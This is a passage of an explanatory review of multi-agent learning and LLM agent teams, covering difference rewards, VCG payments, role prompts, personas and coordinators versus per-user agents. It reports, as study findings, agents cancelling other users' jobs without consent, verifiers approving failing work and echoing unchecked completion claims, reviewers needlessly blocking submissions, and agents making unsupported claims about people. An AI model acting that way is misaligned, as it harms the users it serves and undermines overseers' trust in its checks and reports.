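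*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a standard test for multi-robot learning in which simulated rovers must observe points of interest, and each point counts only if a minimum number of rovers observe it. Coordination gets harder as this minimum rises. Agents that do well on their own rewards end up near what *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls an "on-axis" maximum, where no agent can improve the team's result by acting alone. A shared reward has the same weakness.

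### Charging for the harm to others

Economists reached a similar formula while trying to get people to reveal what they want. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays for the harm that its presence causes to the others, measured by their own reports:

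payment = (the most the others could have had without you) − (what the others get now)

Suppose two developers want the only test machine tonight, which is worth 10 to Ana and 4 to Ben. If both report honestly under VCG, Ana gets the machine and pays 4, the value Ben would have had without her. Her net gain is 10 − 4 = 6, which is the total value with her minus the total value without her. A difference reward is calculated the same way, except that Wolpert and Tumer's reward holds the other participants' actions fixed when one is removed, while VCG reallocates among them.

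Participants can't gain by lying in this mechanism. If Ben claims that the machine is worth 12 to him, he gets it but pays 10 for something he values at 4. More generally, a participant's report can't change what the others could have had without that participant. The participant can therefore raise its net gain only by raising the total value, counting its own true value, and an honest report leads the mechanism to make that total as high as possible.

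Other payment rules lack this property. If Ana had to pay whatever she bid, she would bid less than 10. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) makes a similar point about suppliers, who overstate their costs when the buyer pays them what they ask. If nobody paid anything, both developers would exaggerate as much as they could.

Difference rewards don't require payments as long as one designer controls all the agents. As Wolpert and colleagues put it, the agents' entire "psychology" is at the designer's disposal, so the designer doesn't have to persuade them to be honest. This advantage disappears when agents serve different users. The team's value then depends on what those users want, and a user who exaggerates how much they want their task done can pull the whole team towards it, even if every agent pursues its difference reward perfectly.

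VCG addresses that problem but has drawbacks. According to *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), honest reporting is always a participant's best strategy and nobody loses by taking part, but the money paid in need not equal the money paid out. The mechanism must also find the best outcome once with everyone included and once with each participant removed, which means solving *N* + 1 problems for *N* participants. This is one reason why *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), a study of electricity grids, uses VCG in its theory but does not propose it as the working payment rule. VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If Ben agrees to report a value of zero, Ana gets the machine for free and can reward him privately.

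Auctions can also assign credit within a team. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) builds on a 2020 result by Chang and colleagues. In their setup, agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, as in the simplest form of VCG, and later collects what the next winner pays. Under these rules, the best policy for the whole task is a Nash equilibrium even if each agent only maximises its profit on the current trade.

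The credit calculation assumes that every agent has an exact clone in the market. The clone's bid matches the winner's, so the price equals the full value of continuing the task from that point, and the agent that did the previous step gets full credit. When agents differ in ability, the second-highest bid can be lower, in which case the previous agent gets only part of the credit.

### Goals that nobody fitted together

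Difference rewards give agents distinct goals derived from a single team value, but agents can also have different goals that were not derived this way. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents different preferences about how a group should share its rewards. Each preference is represented by an angle, where 0° means the agent gets all the reward, 45° means it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° means the others get everything. Each agent received its own reward from the game minus a penalty for any gap between the actual distribution and the one it preferred.

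The agents were trained in populations of 30 and played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples from patches that die once an agent takes the last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Selfish agents did badly in both games. The table shows the average total reward for some of the populations.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
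|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |

Uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, and the mixed population averaging 75° earned the most in Cleanup. But the altruists' earnings in HarvestPatch were very unequal. Each altruist's goal was for the others to have the apples, and a few agents came to specialise in eating them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal rewards, the altruists scored 0.29, compared with 0.76 for the mixed population averaging 75°.

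McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse preferences help agents learn policies that work well in more situations. But their mixed and uniform populations also differ in average altruism. They tested both kinds of population at only one average, 45°, where mixing made little difference compared with the variation between runs. They tested no uniform population at 75°, so the large gain in Cleanup could come from moderate altruism rather than from variety. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of preferences was linked to a slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch when average altruism was high, but the same analysis showed no significant effect in Cleanup.

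### When varied behaviour pays

The two-task example from Amir and colleagues showed that the gain from varied behaviour depends on how the team scores its agents' work. They also calculated the gain for other reward structures. The gain is large when one agent is enough to complete a task and every task counts. With four such tasks and four agents, specialists can score 1, while agents that all divide their effort the same way can score only 0.25. There is no gain if only the team's best task counts, or if a task's score depends on the agent that contributes least to it.

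In the two-task example, specialists had no advantage when a task's score was the average effort put into it, but only because agents could divide their effort between tasks. If each agent must commit to one task, identical agents all choose the same one and leave the others undone, so specialists do better.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning achieved the predicted gains in a simple game with four agents and four tasks. The theory also correctly predicted which reward structures favoured variety in simulated navigation and in a game of tag. For example, when the two chasers in tag got credit only if both escapees were caught, they did better by going after different targets.

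*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) uses Amdahl's law to predict when bottlenecks will lead agents to specialise. Under this law, if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *N* workers can finish it at most 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*) times as fast as one. If half the job can run in parallel, two workers can finish it at most 1.33 times as fast, so a second generalist adds little and specialising becomes more attractive. In the cooking game Overcooked-AI, agents specialised more when less of the work could run in parallel, although the correlation was only moderate until the researchers controlled for the number of situations the agents had to learn about.

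Competition can also make agents specialise without anyone designing their rewards to fit together. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) reports that competing learners spread out across different conditions and that this diversity improved their collective performance by 26.5%. In the two-robot example, if visitors split a site's value and site 2 is worth 6 instead of 4, a robot sharing site 1 gains by leaving, because it gets 6 instead of 5. Competition separates agents when the less crowded option gives an agent more than its share of the crowded one, and difference rewards are useful when it doesn't.

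Agents may not need separate rewards or separate networks to divide work. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical networks sense each other better, the agents began to behave differently from one another, and the advantage of giving each agent its own network disappeared.

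## Roles and personas written into prompts

Most designers of language-model teams write a role into each agent's prompt, such as "You are the planner" or "You are the reviewer", instead of training the agents with separate rewards. A role prompt might prevent conflict by keeping agents from doing the same work, or by settling whose decision counts when they disagree. But a model given the planner role can still solve the whole problem itself.

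### Job titles and procedures

In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested how a job title in the prompt affects an agent's performance. They asked an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write programs that predict one column of a dataset from the others. The prompt called the agent a data scientist, a researcher, a data analyst or an engineer, or gave it no title. In other versions, the agent also got a written procedure like one an expert would follow, or a tool that summarises the dataset. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy and have a maximum of 100.

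| What the agent had | WiFi data | Yelp data | Volkert data | EU-IT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No title | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.3 | 35.0 |
| A title (range over four titles) | 37.3 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 | 34.8–35.0 |
| A procedure, no title | 67.0 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 36.8 |
| A procedure and a title | 64.3–67.0 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 | 38.8–40.3 |
| A data tool, no title | 62.0 | 40.8 | 64.6 | 25.6 |

Titles alone made almost no difference. The procedure more than doubled the score on the Yelp data, even without a title. The tool helped on the WiFi data, where the agent needed to know what the data contained, but not on the Yelp or Volkert data, where it needed a better method. Among agents with the tool but different titles, scores on the WiFi data ranged from 62.0 to 78.6, but each configuration ran only once, so the differences may be noise.

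These agents worked alone, so the experiment does not directly test conflict, but it casts doubt on whether titles can divide work. If calling an agent an engineer barely changes the program it writes, an "engineer" and a "researcher" on the same team will probably write nearly the same program. The ball-collecting agents named "Leader" and "Follower" had the same problem.

In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar in teams that search documents to answer questions. Changing only the role text did not reliably improve the answers to 200 questions. Their method derives roles from records of earlier teamwork. It groups agents' turns by what the agent did and what tended to follow, writes an instruction for each group, and trains the model with credit for individual turns. On questions that each require several facts, teams using this method got 31.5% exactly right,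 compared with 20.0% for teams without roles and 16.5% for single agents. Random and shuffled roles also did worse than the learned ones. But the method involves much more than adding a job title to a prompt, because it also changes the model's training.

Agents with different roles can also run on different models. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four models as planner and executor, the agent that carries out the plan. They compared each mixed pair with a blend of the two single-model teams that would cost the same. On a set of real software bugs, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 percentage points above the blend. When the two models swapped roles, they scored 8.1 points below it. On questions about financial documents, where the four models were about equally good, the pairing hardly mattered. Assigning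 roles can therefore improve results when the agents have different abilities to begin with, which two copies of one model do not.

### Roles with permissions

In most teams, nothing stops an agent from doing another agent's job. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the operating system enforces the roles, so no single agent can read the full requirements, do the work and approve it. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit any files. An executor edits the files and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the work.

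The researchers ran 25 of these tasks both with roles enforced in this way and with roles that existed only in the prompts. The teams passed about equally often, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when their role was only a prompt and 72 times when it was enforced. The pass rates alone would not have revealed that many of the verifiers were acting as second programmers.

Enforcement did not make every agent keep to its role. Executors did planning work 416 times under enforced roles, compared with 261 times under prompt-only roles, perhaps because they could no longer see the full requirements. Agents with prompt-only roles also shared their message history, while agents with enforced roles did not, so the drop in verifiers' attempted edits may be partly due to the separate histories. A third version, with enforced permissions and a shared history, gave inconclusive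 results.

Keeping verifiers out of the code did not make them good at verifying. In a separate set of runs that mixed models from three companies, verifiers that gave a verdict approved 49% of the work that failed the automatic tests. Counting missing verdicts as refusals to approve lowers the rate to 22%. Some verifiers repeated the executor's claim to have finished the work and did not check it. They rejected good work much less often than they approved bad work. In a larger experiment with one model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, and adding a planner raised it by 2.4.

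Information also got lost between agents. Planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executors' commands and results. The second figure may understate what the executors knew, since they could follow an instruction without repeating its words.

These drawbacks help explain why a team was worth having only on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues sorted 155 tasks by how well a single agent with full access did on them. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the hardest fifth of tasks, but 7 to 10 points lower on the three easiest fifths. Averaged over all tasks, the team scored half a point higher, which could easily be chance.

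Enforced roles still have a benefit that pass rates don't measure. If a verifier can rewrite the work it approves, its approval is no longer an independent check, and an investigator can't easily tell which agent caused a fault. But I don't think the fall in attempted edits is evidence that the agents cooperated better.

### A reviewer that withholds answers

A role also gives an agent decisions to make, and these can matter more than the division of work. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three agents that ran on the same model and solved competition maths problems. In teams with roles, the agents took turns as planner, executor and reviewer for up to six cycles. The reviewer sent answers it approved to an evaluator, which knew the solution and replied with either a pass, or a fail and a hint. In the comparison teams, each agent got the same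 general prompt and a number for its place in the order, and the third agent decided whether to submit.

The role prompts divided the work. With Google's gemma-4 model, all three agents gave their own final answer in 97% of first cycles without roles, and in none with roles. But the first answers that teams submitted were equally accurate either way. The planner, executor and reviewer were the same model, so dividing the problem between them added no new ability.

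Final accuracy was 92% for teams without roles and 85% for teams with them. The difference arose on problems where the first answer was wrong. Teams without roles went on to find the right answer to 61% of these problems, and teams with roles to only 22%. The reviewers were withholding answers, so teams with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers to these problems, compared with 3.20 for teams without roles, and got far fewer hints.

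To check this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer after every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On a subset of 400 problems, the recovery rate rose from 20% to 61%, about the same as the rate without roles. This was a single run with one model, but the only change was to remove the reviewer's power to block submissions, so it is good evidence that this power caused much of the loss.

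The set-up favours teams that submit often, because the evaluator is always right and a wrong submission has no penalty beyond a lost cycle. If submitting meant releasing code to customers, a cautious reviewer could be well worth having.

Yang and colleagues also show that an experiment can easily credit roles with the effect of feedback. Many systems deliver feedback through the same template as the role instructions, so removing the roles can remove the feedback too. When the researchers withheld feedback from the teams without roles, those teams recovered in only 5% of cases, which made roles appear very helpful.

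The researchers then tried enforcing the roles through message formats. The planner's format had no field for an answer, so the planner could not give one. Enforcement made reviewers less likely to block submissions, but agents often broke the format, and between 8% and 17% of runs never finished. When those runs were counted as failures, enforcement did not significantly raise accuracy for any of the three models.

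### Avoiding clashes by avoiding each other

Anthropic tested role prompts on a larger scale, with swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each had 12 hours to build a fantasy game for web browsers. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a code repository. One prompt told them to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. All the agents were working on one project, so the chief executive did not have to reconcile competing demands from different users.

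The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. They did not run at human speed and their interfaces were incomprehensible. Because no version was good, this is a weak test of whether roles improve a product.

How the agents worked together depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. A swarm of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them into the main version. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals but hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged a high proportion of their proposals and did a good deal of shared work.

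A low number of conflicts doesn't show that agents are cooperating. Giving agents separate files prevents clashing edits, but the contents of those files still have to fit together. Khatua and colleagues describe a pair of coding agents in CooperBench that agreed on who would edit which lines and kept to the agreement, but never discussed the values their code should use. Their changes merged but failed the tests.

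Agents working in pairs succeeded about half as often as a single agent, and the gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks the agents may have had capacity left to coordinate, and on the hardest ones a single agent often failed too. In a small test on 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The researchers read 50 of the failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving questions unanswered. A role prompt would not obviously fix any of these problems. The agents worked in separate copies of the code, so they had no way to check each other's claims.

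Pairs that set out a plan in their first message had conflicting edits in 29% of runs, compared with 52% for other pairs. When agents divided roles successfully, both explicitly confirmed the split, and the best divisions of files specified exact lines. These arrangements weren't randomly assigned, so the pairs that planned well may have been better pairs to begin with. Still, the results suggest that agents need to agree on specific boundaries, which a job title such as "backend engineer" doesn't provide.

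### Agents that choose their own roles

Agents might divide work better if they chose their roles after seeing the task. Dochkina (2026) argues for this in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, drawing on more than 25,000 runs with eight models and up to 256 agents. The main comparison is between four ways of organising a team. Another language model graded the results from 0.25 to 1. The scores below come from a pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini.

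| How agents get their roles | What they see before acting | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One agent assigns all roles | The assigned role | 0.640 |
| Each agent chooses, in a fixed order | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| All choose at once, after announcing their intentions | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
| All choose at once | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

Agents that chose in a fixed order outperformed agents that chose all at once by 44%. In a later test with 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing in a fixed order scored 0.875, 14% higher than the 0.767 for assigned roles. The gains were about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

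Dochkina concludes that designers should stop assigning roles in advance. The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. Agents chose their own roles in three of the four arrangements, and two of those scored well below the arrangement with assigned roles. The best arrangement differed in that each agent could read the finished work of those before it. An agent that can see the legal analysis is already written has a good reason to write something else, whether or not it chose its own role.

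In a more direct test, free roles had small and opposite effects on two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher than with fixed roles, and GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Because GLM-5 did worse with free roles but gained from working in a fixed order, free choice is unlikely to explain that gain.

The fixed order breaks symmetry by giving agents different inputs, as the private numbers did in the server experiment, and these inputs are also useful. It is slow because the sixteenth agent has to wait for the other fifteen. The tasks were artificial, and a grader can't tell from reading a set of reports whether a plan would work. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the runs, but given how titles affected GPT-4o-mini, a new name is weak evidence that an agent did different work.

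Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities also compared chosen with assigned work. A swarm of 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look, while other agents worked independently on assigned sections of the code. Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21, but the swarm used about four times as much text, and about half its finds lay outside the sections assigned to the independent agents. Within those sections, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability. They had only 12 finds in common, so using both methods would have found more than using either alone.

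### A climate game with personas

A persona can go further than a role by telling an agent what it cares about. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether such descriptions change how agents respond to incentives. Their game has four players, who choose at the same time without communicating:

- an industrialist, who pollutes or produces cleanly
- a government, which regulates or doesn't
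- an activist, who campaigns or doesn't
- a citizen, who buys cheap products or green ones

The researchers wrote 53 scenarios with different payoffs. In 41 of them, everyone making the green choice is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is the opposite outcome, with pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products. The researchers call this outcome the "tragedy of the commons", after the problem in which people each overuse a shared resource and ruin it for everyone.

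The experiment had a two-by-two design. Agents either got a description of their character and motives or were told only to act strategically. They also either saw a payoff table for all 16 possible outcomes or had to infer the incentives from a story. Every agent kept its label, such as "Activist", in all four conditions. The researchers ran each scenario five times per condition with four small models, which gave 60 runs per condition for the tragedy scenarios and 205 for the green ones.

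With personas, the agents almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. They also almost never reached it when they had neither personas nor a payoff table. Only the combination of no personas and visible payoffs made a difference, and only for the two Qwen models:

| Model | Tragedy scenarios: equilibrium reached with no personas and visible payoffs | Green scenarios: equilibrium reached with no personas and hidden payoffs | Green scenarios: equilibrium reached with no personas and visible payoffs |
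|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |

Llama and Mistral never reached the equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios under any condition, so those scenarios provide no evidence that personas matter for these models. When payoffs were visible, adding personas cut the rate at which the Qwen models reached the equilibrium from 65% and 90% to nearly zero.

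### Less conflict or less attention to incentives?

When the Qwen agents had personas, showing them the payoffs hardly changed the outcome in the tragedy scenarios. This suggests that personas did not make them more cooperative, because cooperative agents would have weighed each other's payoffs and chosen accordingly. The agents did well in the green scenarios, but there the story, the roles and the payoffs all favored the same choices, so an agent could ignore the payoffs and still reach the equilibrium.

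One of the tragedy scenarios shows how ignoring an assigned role can be harmful. A trade embargo has blocked imports of green technology, clean production is impossible, and polluting factories earn seven times their normal profit. An industrialist that chooses clean production here is disregarding the situation more than protecting a shared resource. If the agent represented a real company, it would have avoided a clash with the activist by failing that company.

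The measure is also strict, since all four players have to make the matching choice. If an agent labelled "Activist" campaigns every time, the group can't reach the tragedy outcome, even if the industrialist pollutes in every run. The rate can therefore be zero even when the other three often act selfishly.

Even without personas, the agents did not reliably follow their incentives. Qwen2.5-32B reached the equilibrium in 90% of the tragedy runs but only 16.6% of the green ones, although it could see the payoffs in both. Perhaps the instruction to act strategically, together with a table of numbers, pushed the model towards selfish-looking choices regardless of the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge that a table of 16 outcomes may be more than such models can process.

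Personas can change the outcome of a game without changing its payoffs, because they may stop a model from acting on its own payoff. But the effect is hard to control. When the researchers tried seven wordings of the personas with the same payoffs, a typical scenario produced more than two different outcomes, and some produced five. All four models tested are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so larger current models may respond to payoffs differently.

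### Disagreeable teammates

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, studied personality instead of social position. They told every agent in a team that it was very unkind, uncooperative, selfish and distrustful, among other things, and compared these teams with ordinary ones. Among GPT-4o agents on coding tasks, disagreements rose from almost none to 45% of what the agents expressed. The effect on the teams' work depended on the task and the model. The table shows the average number of milestones teams completed, as judged by a language model.

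| Model | Coding: ordinary | Coding: disagreeable | Research: ordinary | Research: disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |

In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. In research, where five agents developed ideas through open discussion, three of the four models did much worse. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that hostility does less harm in coding because a program has to satisfy the same formal rules however rudely the agents discuss it. That is plausible, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek also completed fewer coding milestones, and with only five coding tasks, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real loss.

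Disagreeable personas harmed bargaining most. Ordinary GPT-4o buyers and sellers agreed on a price in 37% of negotiations, and disagreeable ones in 1%. For DeepSeek and Claude, agreement fell to zero. The disagreeable GPT-4o agents did negotiate, moving from their opening offers in 90% of runs, but they almost never accepted an offer. Agents told to be kind and cooperative agreed in 71% of negotiations. As in the climate game, a higher rate of agreement is not necessarily good for the principals, because a seller can always make a deal by accepting any price.

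The hostile adjectives caused part of the damage. With a milder prompt that described agents as candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus, GPT-4o completed 8.9 research milestones, close to its usual 10.5, and reached agreement in 16% of negotiations. But Grok-3 and DeepSeek did almost as badly in research with the milder prompt as with the hostile one.

A pilot with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek gives little support to the idea that one disagreeable agent can help an otherwise ordinary team by stopping the others from agreeing too soon. The researchers tried this critic in each of three positions in the team. In all 18 combinations of model, task and position, the team with a critic completed fewer milestones than the ordinary team. The researchers recommended putting the critic in the lead position, where it did the least damage in four of six comparisons.

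## One agent per user compared with one agent for everyone

Agents can also differ in whom they work for. When several people share a budget or a calendar, each can use their own agent, or they can all use a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, a single agent did better than a pair, but the experiment could not show whether divided goals or divided information held the pair back. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a larger comparison that helps to separate these explanations.

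### Four shared resources

They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and tested up to five models in each:

- **Compute budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared allowance of tokens, the units of text that a model writes. The allowance can't cover all the jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Four developers each want a bug fix merged before a release deadline. Every fix must pass automatic tests, and the one or two test machines don't have time for all four.
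- **Clinic.** Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the displaced patient.
- **Group order.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking. One of them has made a specific request, and the final order either honours it or doesn't.

The 74 scenarios outside the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each environment, the researchers compared a coordinator with two kinds of team in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could message each other in a talking team but not in a "silent" one.

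In one compute-budget scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the allowance is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute, so the allowance runs out after about five hours. Each job takes 15 hours, so unless the agents step in, the whole allowance is used up before any job finishes.

A better plan is to run five of Viktor's ten jobs and all 40 of Nadia's, which executives need for a launch decision on Monday, and to stop the rest. This takes 99 million tokens. Rosa would not mind, since her job can wait until Friday. But when each user has a separate agent, Rosa has told only her own agent this, while a single coordinator for everyone has that information from the start.

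### Coordinators did better in all four

The table shows average results for two Claude models.

| What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: talking team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
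| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order: special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams did even worse on the compute budget, at 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5, and they rarely honoured the special request in group orders. In the clinic, however, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams with four of the five models, and clearly better with Opus 5 (81.0% compared with 69.5%). The clinic's agents share a calendar and patient notes, so they can follow much of what the others do without messages. Sending a message also ends an agent's turn, which may interrupt a booking.

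The compute-budget result holds for all five models. The coordinator beat the talking team in 18 of 25 scenarios with Qwen3.8-max, the model with the narrowest margin, and in all 22 usable scenarios with Opus 5. The researchers chose how much each job was worth, but the winner hardly ever changed when they tried other values that kept the same order of priority. The clinic comparison probably favours coordinators a little, because the researchers screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well on them.

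All these scores measure the group's results, so an agent that pushes hard for its own user's jobs may lower the score even when it is doing what its user asked.

### Doing too little and doing too much

Agents in larger teams often did nothing. In the compute-budget scenarios, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Each agent would rather see another agent's jobs stopped than its own, so each may have been waiting for the others to act. The scenarios for large and small teams also contained different jobs, which could account for some of the decline.

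The system let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. That makes sense when too many jobs are running, because cancelling some lets others finish. A team can therefore have less open conflict and still produce less, although researchers whose jobs were cancelled would not see the cancellations as cooperation.

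In group orders, agents made at least one edit that went against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. They also made claims about people that were unsupported by anything they had read, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. They ran this check only on teams, so the figures don't show whether separate agents make more unsupported claims than a coordinator does. The figures also don't show that these claims caused the teams to fail.

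Written rules helped only partly. One rule barred agents from changing another person's items without permission from that person's agent. With the full set of rules, teams honoured the special request more often, in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5. But 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs still included an edit that went against it.

### Divided goals or divided information

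The clinic scenarios come in two versions that help show how much divided information matters. In one, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones to say that he started an antibiotic last night and needs a blood test today. In the other, he only asks to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic in passing when she phones about her inhaler. A coordinator hears both calls, but in a team the facts are split between two agents.

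If divided information were the only problem, the coordinator's lead would disappear when each patient gives all the facts in one call. The table shows that lead in percentage points.

| Model | All facts in one call | Facts scattered over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

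For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, the single agent does better than the team mostly because the team's facts are split among its agents. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, splitting the facts makes little difference, and the teams do worse even when each agent receives all the information it needs.

Opus 5 agents often had the facts but failed to act on them. For 80% of the patients they missed in the scattered version, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end of the run. For 57%, the agent that last handled the patient already knew everything relevant. Most of these patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents did not move a routine one. Sonnet 5 agents more often lacked information. At least one agent had all the facts for only 47% of the patients they missed. The agents usually offered these patients something other than an appointment, such as a place on the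 waiting list or self-care advice.

Divided goals don't seem to explain this. An agent whose only goal is to help its own caller should be quick to take another patient's slot, but these agents were too slow to do so. They may have been reluctant to change others' bookings. The coordinator has all the routine appointments on its own list. In a team, they are spread over several agents, and cancelling another agent's booking takes an extra confirmation.

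Much of the problem in group orders was timing. The special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. The software delivers a message only once the recipient finishes its turn, so an agent can pay while the message is still waiting. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had seen it before paying, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not.

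Dividing information between agents can lead to worse decisions even when nobody's goals conflict. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 workplace tasks in which all the users wanted the same outcome. A single agent with access to everyone's information made the right decision in 72% of runs on average. With one agent per user, this fell to 53% when the agents talked directly and 49% when all messages went through a central agent. The separate agents had to ask each other for facts. Those that talked directly gathered 57% of what they needed, compared with 96% for the single agent. All the agents had strict privacy instructions, which probably made them share less.

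### Instructions, leads and rankings

The clinic teams needed neither a coordinator nor a shared goal to catch up. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three extra instructions:

- Check today's booked appointments for one to move before offering an urgent patient anything else.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book the patient before ending the call.

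With these instructions, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. This shows that most of the failures came from what the agents did, and that they could do better while still serving separate patients. Coordinators using the same models had succeeded 84.3% and 74.2% of the time, but without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team beats an equally well-instructed coordinator.

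Group orders needed a software change. The researchers reran failed orders and blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73% of reruns with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the change. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference, because a lead can also pay before reading its messages.

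When agents shared a compute budget, adding a lead helped a great deal. The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own that told the others how to divide the allowance. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Teams with either kind of lead beat the leaderless team at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value relative to the compute they used, these teams also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users, but not sixteen. The coordinator was asked only to do its best for everyone. Technical errors also removed more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs with leads given the ranking instruction.

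In the merge queue, the ranking seems to matter more than the lead. In the hardest scenario, the four fixes need 130 minutes on a single test machine, but the release is 105 minutes away.

| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Talking team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told to treat the fixes as one release and agree on an order | 81% | 58% |
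| Team told to treat the fixes as one release and rank them by the harm from a delay | 100% | 59% |
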